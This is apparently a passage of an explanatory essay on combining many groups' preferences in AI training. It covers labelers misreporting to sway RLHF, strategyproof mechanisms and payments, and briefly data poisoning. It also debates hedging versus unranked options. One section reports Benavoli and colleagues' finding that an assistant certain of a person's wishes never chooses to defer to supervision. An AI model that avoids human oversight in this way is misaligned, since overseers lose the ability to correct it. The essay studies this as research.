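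They tested a similar veto rule with 100 personas played by gpt-5-mini and 100 statements on each of six political topics, giving the rule only 20 personas and 20 statements at a time. On abortion, the chosen statement needed an average ε of 0.0008 to be in the core, compared with 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.0865 for the statement with the most first choices. Asking the model to write a compromise from descriptions of the sampled personas also worked fairly well for the mixed population, with an ε of 0.003. For a population of conservative personas, however, its ε was 0.107, compared with 0.001 for the veto rule. All the voters were simulated, and the method selects a finished statement without training a policy.

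Two methods for training language models use related objectives, but neither combines the rewards of many people. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces a reward with its quantile, which removes the reward's original zero point and unit, but it uses only one reward function. *GTAlign* (2025) maximizes the square root of the product of the user's welfare score and the language model's welfare score.

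## What can people gain by misreporting their preferences?

Even after rescaling, people can gain influence by misreporting how they feel about particular options. A developer often can't detect this, since only a group's members know what they want. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports. People can then report honestly without losing out, even if they know nothing about the other participants.

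### False reports in the four-model table

Suppose the two groups rate the four models themselves and the developer minimizes worst-group loss. If both groups report honestly, the developer chooses model B. Group 1 much prefers A, so it exaggerates its losses under the other three.

| Model | Group 1, true loss | Group 1, reported loss | Group 2, honest report | Worst reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
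| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The developer now releases A. Group 1's true loss falls from 0.33 to 0.10, and group 2's rises from 0.34 to 0.46.

Groups can also gain by misreporting under averaging. With equal weights and honest reports, the developer chooses A. If group 2 reports a loss of 0.60 for A instead of 0.46, A's average rises to 0.35 and the developer chooses C, which lowers group 2's true loss to 0.38. If group 2 also reports 0.60 for C, it gets B, its favourite. Minimax regret selects C when reports are honest, but group 1 can switch the choice to A with a small misreport, 0.25 for C instead of 0.20.

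When both groups lie, the developer may no longer choose the compromise model, C. Suppose the developer accepts any number from 0 to 1, and each group reports 0 for its favourite and 1 for everything else. Under averaging, A and B tie at 0.5 and beat C, which scores 1. Under worst-group choice, all four models tie at 1, so the developer could even choose D, which is worse than B and C for both groups.

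### What changes under unanimity?

If every weighting is admissible, the developer ranks one model above another only when no group reports a higher loss for the first model. A single group can block a ranking with a false report, but it can create one only if the other groups already agree with that ranking. For any one pair of models, a group gains nothing by lying, because its honest report already blocks every ranking that would hurt it.

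The incentive to misreport returns when the developer has to choose among the models that remain. Let D be the existing model, which the developer will replace only with a model that ranks above it. B and C both rank above D, and the developer picks B because its worst-group loss is lower. Group 1 prefers C, so it reports a loss of 0.35 for B, just above the 0.34 it reports for D. The developer then releases C because B no longer ranks above D. Group 2 can likewise block C by reporting a loss of 0.41 for it. If both groups do this, D stays in place and both are worse off than they would be with B or C.

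Narrowing the set of admissible weights lets a developer rank more models, but it also weakens the protection against misreporting for single pairs, because the ranking then depends on the size of each reported loss. For example, when group 2's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, honest reports leave A and C unranked. Group 1 can get A ranked above C by reporting a loss of 0.23 for C instead of 0.20, even though group 2 prefers C.

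### What one labeler can do to RLHF

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the same problem when people compare answers instead of reporting losses. Each of k labelers receives n fixed pairs of answers. A labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features. Labelers choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their true weights if they are honest and false weights if they are strategic. They care about the final policy, not about how accurately the developer estimates their reward.

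In one of their examples, restated here in terms of detail and warmth, answer a has 0.5 units of each feature, and answer b has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. Labeler 1 values only detail, and labeler 2 values only warmth. The total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a developer who maximizes the total chooses a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the developer chooses b. Labeler 1's reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. If labeler 2 instead values both features equally, the same lie also benefits labeler 1 under MaxMin-RLHF.

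The harm from misreporting can be much larger than the liar's gain. Suppose ten of eleven labelers would each get a reward of about 1 from answer a and nothing from answer b, while the eleventh would get 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Answer b also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to care about that feature ten times as strongly as anyone else cares about anything, the developer can end up choosing b. The total true reward then falls from about 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a general version of this example to prove that one strategic labeler can make a method that maximizes total reward perform almost arbitrarily badly.

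The lie in this case works only if the liar can report a much stronger preference than the others have. Scaling every labeler's weights to the same length would prevent it, but the lie about warmth would still succeed because it also changes the direction of labeler 1's weights.

### The cost of strict strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, however many comparisons it uses. They turn voting problems into RLHF problems and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, if voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, any strategyproof rule without randomness always picks the same voter's favorite option.

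Following one labeler can greatly reduce the total value to the group. Suppose there are ten labelers, and the one the method follows values option X at 1 and option Y at just under 1, while the other nine value X at almost nothing and Y at 1. The method selects X, for a total of about 1, when Y would give nearly 10. Picking the labeler at random doesn't help in general. Suppose each of the ten has a different favourite, which the others value at almost nothing, and all share a second choice, which they like almost as much as their favourite. A random labeler's favourite still gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 10.

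To escape this result, the developer has to restrict the problem or tolerate small gains from lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues do both, with a method based on medians:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from their comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind that labeler's answers.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, considering every combination of weights from these regions.
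4. Choose the policy whose lowest reward over all these medians is highest.

If three labelers give warmth weights of −1, 2 and 5, the median is 2. If the third labeler reported 500, the median would still be 2. Someone who wants more warmth but faces a negative median can't raise it by misreporting either, because their honest weight is already above the median.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes the rest. The assumption fails for answers a and b, because more detail means less warmth. Suppose three labelers have weights for detail and warmth of (2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 0.4). The medians are 1 and 0.6, so the developer chooses a, which has a reward of 0.80, over b, which has 0.75. The third labeler prefers b and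 can get it by claiming a weight of 2 for detail, which raises the median for detail to 2.

When the assumption holds and the developer observes the reported weights directly, the method is exactly strategyproof. If the developer instead estimates the weights from comparisons, the gain from lying is at most on the order of κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features. The factor κ is large if a labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the developer might choose. Lying can still help because an estimated weight can have the wrong sign, and exaggerating the weight makes that error less likely. This exaggeration does not worsen the bound on the policy's total reward.

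That bound puts the shortfall in average reward at roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n). If the number of labelers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The first term should disappear as labelers are added, but only if the median weight approaches the average weight, which it doesn't when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 4, the average is 1 and the median is −1 no matter how many people take part. The developer would remove a feature that a large minority strongly wants. The argument for the method is theoretical, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards to future work.

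### When does ordinary RLHF reward exaggeration?

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, setting aside the problem of estimating those preferences. They describe a model by its impact, which is how much of each feature it delivers compared with choosing answers at random. If one of a query's two answers is 2 units warmer than the other and the model chooses it 80% of the time, the query contributes 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 units of warmth. The model's impact is the average of these contributions over the queries it will face.

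A person's benefit is the sum of the features' impacts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so maximizing total benefit means maximizing a linear function over that set. A method is strategyproof, meaning no one can gain by misreporting, exactly when each person in effect receives their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on other people's reports.

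One such method has people vote on which answer to each query is better. It can use any voting rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. A vote counts only which answer a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of that preference achieves nothing. Random dictatorship, which answers each query as a randomly drawn person would, is one such rule. A single model can reproduce the average impact of random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

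The same analysis applies to RLHF that pools comparisons without recording who made them. If the training queries match the deployed ones, the pooled model has the same impact as picking a random labeler for each query and copying their choice. When labelers always choose the answer they prefer, this amounts to a vote on every query and is strategyproof.

When people's choices are partly random, they can manipulate the method by exaggerating their preferences. Someone with a slight preference for X, a reward difference of 0.5, chooses it 62% of the time. If they behave as though the difference were 5, they choose it 99% of the time. If they have 1% of the labeling weight, this raises X's share of the pooled choices by about 0.4 percentage points. Exaggerating more always raises the share slightly further, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal.

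People can gain by exaggerating because the inconsistency in their choices is used to infer how strongly they feel. This also makes lying harder to define, because a person who thinks carefully and always picks the answer they slightly prefer produces the same data as someone who exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by not allowing labelers to change individual choices after making them, since such a change could just correct a random slip.

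The strategyproof case also requires the model to keep choosing answers at random in the fitted proportions. Developers often train further toward the highest-scoring answer, and then even perfectly consistent labelers can gain by lying. In the earlier example, 60% preferred X to Y, but Y came first under the fitted reward because it beat its own paraphrase, Y′, every time. If more than a third of X's supporters falsely claim that Y′ is better than Y, Y's average win rate falls below X's 60% and X comes first.

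Random dictatorship can lose much of the possible benefit when a few people care intensely about one outcome and everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. If 99 people prefer X by 0.01 each and one prefers Y by 10, it chooses X 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses have no limit in general. But when they calculated the losses from people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers (the last from 2,387 annotators), random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible benefit in all four cases. The calculation assumes that the recorded choices were honest, so it measures how much benefit is lost by using a strategyproof method but not how much lying the method would prevent.

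### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can remove the incentive to lie while still letting the strength of preferences count. Suppose the developer chooses whichever of the four models has the lowest total reported loss, and charges each group for the extra loss its presence causes the other. If both groups report honestly, the developer chooses A. Group 2's loss is then 0.12 higher than under its favourite model, so group 1 pays 0.12. Group 2 pays nothing because A is group 1's favourite.

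If group 2 lies to get C, its loss falls by 0.08, but it pays 0.10 for raising group 1's loss. If it lies to get B, its loss falls by 0.12, but it pays 0.23, so either lie leaves it worse off. Each group's loss plus its payment equals the total loss minus an amount the group can't affect, so every group wants the developer to minimize the true total.

This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several papers that apply payment rules to RLHF, often by extending VCG. One of these, by Sun and colleagues (2024), covers fine-tuning with several reward models. In a direct version, each group submits a reward model, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the sum of the reward models. To calculate a group's charge, the developer also needs to know how well the other groups would have done without that group, which could mean an extra training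 run for every group.

The same charges don't remove the incentive to lie under worst-group choice. Group 1 would pay 0.12 for its false report in the first table but lower its loss by 0.23, so it would still gain from lying. Payments also require money and loss to have a common unit, which brings back the problem of comparing groups. A poor group may offer less than a rich one to avoid the same harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, though they may suit settings such as advertising, where participants already pay for influence.

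If the developer can't find the exact optimum, VCG's guarantee no longer follows automatically. Auction researchers face a similar problem when they train neural networks to allocate goods and set prices. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training that penalizes the most a bidder could gain by misreporting:

highest utility from any false report − utility from an honest report

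The training procedure has to search for the best lie, and a weak search may miss it. A mechanism can then appear truthful during training and turn out to be manipulable when someone searches harder.

Hao and Duan (2024) reward labelers with influence instead of money, giving more weight over time to those who prove accurate. This makes sense when a question has a right answer, but it is harder to apply to groups that want different things.

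### Poisoned data, careless users and dishonest clients

A strategic labeler lies to get a policy they prefer, while someone who poisons training data may only want to damage the model. Defences against poisoning usually assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and can either change it in any way or only flip preferences. The developer then looks for a policy that still works under the worst such change. The developer doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, but this approach gives an honest labeler no reason to stay honest.

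Other bad labels come from people who aren't paying attention. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study products such as ChatGPT that occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. They model the chance that a user picks the first answer as

0.5 + η × (p − 0.5)

where p is the share of all people who would prefer that answer and η is the user's attentiveness. At η = 0, the user picks at random. To estimate η, the developer generates the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model. If people prefer the stronger model's answers 70% of the time on average, a fully attentive user should choose them about 70% of the time, and one with η = 0.5 about 60%. The developer then trains only on labels from the more attentive users.

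A user with sincere but unusual tastes could look careless under this test, because they may like the weaker model's answers just as much. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their average preferences differ. A strategic user could easily pass the test by answering honestly on most topics and lying only on the few they care about.

Evidence that labelers misreport their preferences is scarce. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might slant their answers to promote their own views, but they document no case in a deployed system. One labeler among thousands has little to gain, since the shift was only 0.4 percentage points even for someone with 1% of the weight. The incentive is much stronger when a few named groups each submit their own reward model, or when many labelers coordinate.

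In federated learning, a client can lie without changing any labels. Under standard training, it can gain influence by claiming to have more examples than it does. Under agnostic training, it can do so by reporting a falsely high loss. If two groups start with equal weights and both have a true loss of 0.3, but one keeps reporting 0.9, that group has 95% of the weight after five updates with a step size of 1. Secure aggregation makes such a lie harder to trace because it hides each client's report. A developer can limit the influence gained from a false loss, even an undetected one, by capping every group's weight at 0.6.

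## Should an AI system that serves many people hedge or leave options unranked?

Even if every group reports honestly, a developer may find that the order of models A and C depends on which weighting from 0.4 to 0.6 is used. The developer can hedge, which completes the ranking, or leave the pair unranked and let someone else choose. The better option depends partly on moral arguments that no training experiment can settle.

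### The case for hedging

A deployed system has to do something. An assistant that declines to answer still produces a result that suits some users better than others, and a company that can't decide between two new models keeps running the old one. Suppose the old model is D and the new ones are A and C. For any weight on group 2 between 0.4 and 0.6, D's weighted loss is at least 0.06 higher than A's or C's, and picking the wrong one of A and C adds at most 0.028. While the company waits for agreement, it therefore incurs more than twice the extra loss that choosing wrongly between A and C could cause.

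Another practical reason to hedge is that if training relies on unanimity alone, its result can depend on where it starts. In the earlier example with a single number θ, group 1 wants 0, group 2 wants 1, and the weighted loss is lowest when θ equals group 2's weight. If that weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the loss under every admissible weighting, but raising it further increases the loss under some of them. If training stops when the weightings disagree, a run that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.4, and a run that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. Hedging over the range gives 0.5 from either start.

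The moral argument is that a developer can justify the result to the people who fare worst. Under B, group 2 has an error rate of 0.34, and the developer can tell its members that no available model would have served them better. Under A, the developer could only say that other people's gains outweighed their errors. But group 1 deserves an explanation too, since its error rate is 0.33 under B and would have been 0.10 under A. A developer who minimizes worst-case regret over all weightings would release C, and could assure every group that its error rate is within 10 points of the lowest it could have had. Wanting to justify a model to every group therefore doesn't determine which hedge to use.

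Rawls's difference principle is also narrower than the training objective inspired by it. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, and that they also require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Scholars disagree about whether the basic structure includes private companies or only legally coercive institutions. The least advantaged members of society also may not be the group with the highest error rate, since lawyers with difficult questions may get more wrong answers than poor people with easy ones.

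### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, where they couldn't favour themselves because they didn't know what position they would occupy. He expected them to give priority to the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever gave the highest overall return. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested what principles people would choose for an AI assistant.

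The researchers recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies the researchers described them as human. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the players who started out worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

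The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Version | People recruited | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| Basic, repeated | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear effect |

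An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72% to 28%. The two large preregistered studies give the most reliable estimates. Participants given neutral labels still saw charts of the outcomes, so the lack of a clear effect among them suggests that the wording of the principles matters.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would want for another round. In the study with 890 people, some participants had benefited from helping the disadvantaged but would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to the principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Among participants who had benefited from maximizing the harvest but would now lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept to their choice. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to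 a principle. The control group had also known from the start that the principle would help them, so some had probably chosen it out of self-interest.

These results support priority for the worst-off more than hedging. Because the researchers assigned the fields at random, a participant who cared only about the expected bonus could treat all four as equally likely and choose the largest harvest. In the basic version, attitudes to risk explained about 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. Some of these explanations may be rationalizations, since people gave them after seeing the outcome, but the pattern still looks more like a moral preference than caution about unknown weights.

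The experiment also made the choice unusually simple. It measured everyone's benefit in the same unit, trees. Participants couldn't leave the two principles unranked or choose a mixed rule, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximizing the harvest. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments found support for mixed rules.

### Arguments for incomplete objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of such outcomes can satisfy certain principles that each seem hard to deny. In one of these theorems, four principles lead in a circle:

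1. Start with a population whose members all have excellent lives. Making them better off and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make the outcome worse.
2. If the number added is large enough, an equal population of the same total size, with everyone slightly better off than the added people, is at least as good.
3. Making everyone in that equal population slightly better off is an improvement.
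4. For some starting population, however, the first outcome is at least as good as any in which all lives are barely worth living, including the one in step 3.

The starting population is then both worse than another outcome and at least as good as it, which is a contradiction. Eckersley expects similar conflicts wherever objectives compete. Since people don't agree on which principle to give up, he considers it irresponsible to build a complete ranking into a system that makes high-stakes decisions. He proposes leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or assigning probabilities to different complete rankings.

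Neither proposal can satisfy every step in a circle. If some steps are left unranked, there must be at least two of them, because the other steps would imply a ranking for a single unranked pair. If probabilities are assigned to complete rankings instead, each ranking violates at least one of the circle's n steps. The chances of violating the steps therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one step has a chance of 1/n or higher of being violated.

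The theorems don't apply directly to weights on a fixed set of groups, because any single weighting of their losses gives a complete ranking without a circle. The argument also supports uncertainty more clearly than refusal to rank, since probabilities over complete rankings would satisfy it. Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. If all weights on group 2 from 0.4 to 0.6 are equally likely, A has a 78% chance of being better than C, a lead of 56 percentage points. A developer would then release A if the required lead were 50 points, but ask for supervision if it were 60.

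Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the stronger claim that some choices would remain hard even with complete information. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother. Even if he knew exactly what he would contribute and how she would fare, it's possible that neither option would be better. The options aren't equal either, because if they were, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice, and it doesn't.

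A and C pass the same test. If we lower both of C's losses by 0.01, A still has the lower weighted loss at some weightings from 0.4 to 0.6 and C at others. Both of C's losses must fall by more than 0.028 for C to have the lower weighted loss throughout the range.

Wang argues that experts could agree completely on which values matter and also agree that no exact exchange rate between those values is correct. A single reward function can't represent that judgment, and neither can a Pareto set, because it leaves too much unranked, including pairs that every sensible weighting ranks the same way. Wang proposes giving the system several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it prefer one option to another only when every model scores it higher. This is the intersection quasi-ordering with a short list of weightings.

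Wang says robust optimization differs because it assumes that a correct weighting exists and hedges over a continuous range. Using a continuous range makes no difference to a ranking that requires every weighting to agree. Someone who believed in a correct weighting but didn't know what it was would also fail to rank A and C, even after a small improvement to one of them. The case for refusal therefore depends on the premise that no correct weighting exists. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field accept that the student's choice is hard in this way, but doesn't argue against the minority who attribute the difficulty to a lack of knowledge. Even if the premise is true, it only gives a system a reason to recognize hard choices, and the system can still act on them.

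*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) connects incomplete preferences with human control. In the paper's model, an assistant can act, do nothing or defer to a person, who may approve its plan or switch it off. The assistant tries to maximize the person's utility, which it learns from their choices. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes chooses wrongly and the assistant is certain of what they want, deferring is never its best option.

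A person may have two aims and have to choose between options that each serve a different one. If she weighs the aims differently each time, her choices look like errors, and an assistant that is certain would again avoid her supervision. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to call options incomparable, and that the assistant must learn several utilities instead of one.

This is a good argument for changing how developers collect feedback. If someone is torn between two answers and picks each half the time, an ordinary reward model scores them as equally good. But allowing incomparability doesn't secure human control by itself. If the person makes genuine errors and the assistant is certain, the assistant still has a better option than deferring. The model behind the argument also includes only one person, so it doesn't address whom an assistant should defer to when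 groups disagree. Wang also doubts the remedy, because few people can reliably distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty.

### Neither approach avoids a value judgment

Hedging can make a value judgment look like technical caution. A developer could use the losses in the four-model table to justify A, B or C, depending on the admissible set and on whether it hedges on loss or regret. In each case, it could truthfully claim to have protected users against a worst case. The developer can also influence the result through its choice of groups and units. None of these choices is visible in the final score, but publishing them would at least let people dispute them.

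Leaving options unranked makes the disagreement visible, but something still determines the outcome. Wang gives the example of self-driving cars, which choose a path by minimizing a weighted sum of penalties for safety, comfort, progress and other aims. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios. Nobody claims that the weights are ethically right, yet they affect how the car distributes risk among people on the road. When a panel can't agree on weights for a language model, an engineer or a default setting may likewise determine them.

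Repeated choices among unranked options can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose the developer starts with the improved version of C, which has losses of 0.19 and 0.37. It is unranked against A, so the developer may switch to A. The developer may then switch to the original C, which is also unranked against A, and both groups now have a higher loss than at the start. A developer who hedges with the same criterion every time avoids this, because that criterion ranks all the models. A developer with an incomplete ranking can also avoid it by recording rejected models and never switching to one that ranks below any of them.

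### Acting on an incomplete ranking

Eckersley lists several things a system could do when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, choosing at random, asking for supervision and searching for a clearly better option. He considers none of them ideal. Wang thinks choosing at random between two holiday cities is fine, but that it is often inappropriate in a case like the student's.

Asking the user works best when only the user bears the consequences. Someone choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona can say how much architecture matters compared with cost. But a manager who asks an assistant to draft a work schedule has a weaker claim to decide how much the staff's convenience counts. Asking also takes time, so a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

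An assistant can also offer several answers, leaving out any that another answer beats under every admissible weighting. In the four-model table, it would offer A and C but not B or D. Offering several answers takes more of the user's attention, and many people may take the first one. It works only if different people can use different answers.

For a shared policy, the developer can leave the remaining choice to a public procedure. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances improves access for sicker patients but increases transport time and risk. The researchers identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, including deaths and differences between regions, and left the choice among them to the policy community. Once adopted, any of these policies automatically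 ranks the patients for each new liver, so the policies themselves can stay unranked during public debate without delaying a transplant.

The procedure might be a vote or a choice behind a veil of ignorance. Both take time, and a vote gives participants incentives to misreport their preferences, as the previous section described. But a public decision can give people a reason to accept an outcome they dislike, which a developer's private choice of weights cannot do.

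A steerable model avoids some of these disputes by taking the weights as an input at the time of use. Methods that combine trained policies, such as MPO, can do this without retraining. If a system could give group 1 the answers of model A and group 2 those of model B, their losses would be 0.10 and 0.34, the lowest available to each, and the developer would no longer have to trade one group's errors against the other's. But the developer would still choose the default weights and the permitted range, and many users may never change the default.

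### Is it better to apply preferences after training?

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways of building a system that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The developer can build users' preferences into the training loss, for instance by penalizing missed cases more than false alarms, or can train the system to give accurate probabilities and let users apply their preferences afterwards.

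Gans proves that, under two conditions, training for accurate probabilities is at least as good as training with built-in preferences for every user who maximizes expected utility. Roughly, building in preferences must make additional information less valuable during training, and the resulting predictors must be comparable in how informative they are. Under these conditions, training with built-in preferences produces estimates that cluster more closely around the average, and users can't later recover distinctions that the system never learned.

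Suppose half of all patients have a disease. One predictor divides the patients into two equal groups with risks of 20% and 80%, and a less informative one gives risks of 30% and 70%. If a missed case and a needless treatment each count as a loss of 1, a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 50%. The expected loss per patient is 0.20 with the more informative predictor and 0.30 with the other.

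If a needless treatment has a loss of 3 instead, the doctor should treat only when the reported risk is above 75%. The more informative predictor still reduces the expected loss from 0.50, the loss from treating nobody, to 0.40. The other predictor never reports a risk above 75%, so it doesn't help this doctor, although it helps the one who weighs the errors equally.

Gans also analyses RLHF as a way of building preferences into a model. RLHF improves results when the objective is stable and the reward model measures it well. He argues that when objectives vary, concentrating a language model on one weighting of them makes it less useful for the others. The alternative is to keep a wider range of answers and select among them later.

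In the earlier example with answers X and Y, the reference model gave each answer half the time, and RLHF with β = 0.5 raised X's share to 89%. Four draws from the reference model include at least one Y 94% of the time, compared with 37% for the trained model. A selector trying to serve group 2 with four draws from the trained model would therefore usually have no Y to choose.

The theorem about predictors doesn't by itself show that this advice holds for language models. It compares predictors with the same average estimate, but RLHF can also raise the average quality of answers, so Gans analyses the two cases separately. Sampling many answers and discarding most of them also takes more computation each time someone uses the system.

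The advice can reverse even for predictors if people can't make good use of probabilities. Gans cites a study in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. Building in preferences is then better if the effort it saves people outweighs the information it loses. A simpler display, such as a few risk categories, can often save the same effort without changing the training.

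Choosing the weights late is most useful when users can apply different preferences to the same system. If one policy must apply to everyone, the developer still has to choose weights eventually, but may know more and have better options by then.

### Matching the approach to the decision

When an AI system can give different users different answers, the developer has little reason to impose one compromise on all of them. Hedging still makes sense for the default that people get before they express a preference. For a shared policy, the developer can discard the options that lose under every admissible weighting and ask the people affected to choose among the rest. Until they choose, the developer can use a hedge, as long as it presents the hedge as provisional.

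If a decision is easy to reverse, the choice between unranked options matters less. The developer could try A for a month and then C, and learn from both. Before an irreversible decision, it may be worth taking more time to deliberate, but only if the existing arrangement is tolerable. Hedging on loss is most justified when a bad outcome would ruin a group's prospects and extra benefits elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

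What people disagree about also matters. If they disagree about the future mix of users, the developer can use probabilities or hedge over a range of forecasts until better data arrive.

When the disagreement is about scales, a hedge may just protect whichever group's losses are measured in the smaller unit, so unanimity is safer. Suppose the groups have equal moral claims, but a unit of group 2's loss may be worth anywhere from half to twice as much as a unit of group 1's. Group 2's weight could then be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. A no longer ranks above B throughout that range, but C does, so the developer can still reject B without settling the exact conversion rate.

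Disagreement about values is the strongest reason to leave options unranked. Suppose one stakeholder proposes a weight of 0.4 for group 2 and another proposes 0.6. Hedging on loss selects C, as the second stakeholder would, and the first stakeholder's proposal has no effect. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may welcome this result, but the first stakeholder has no reason to accept the hedge as neutral. Stakeholders who expect the developer to hedge this way also have an incentive to propose more extreme weights than they believe in.
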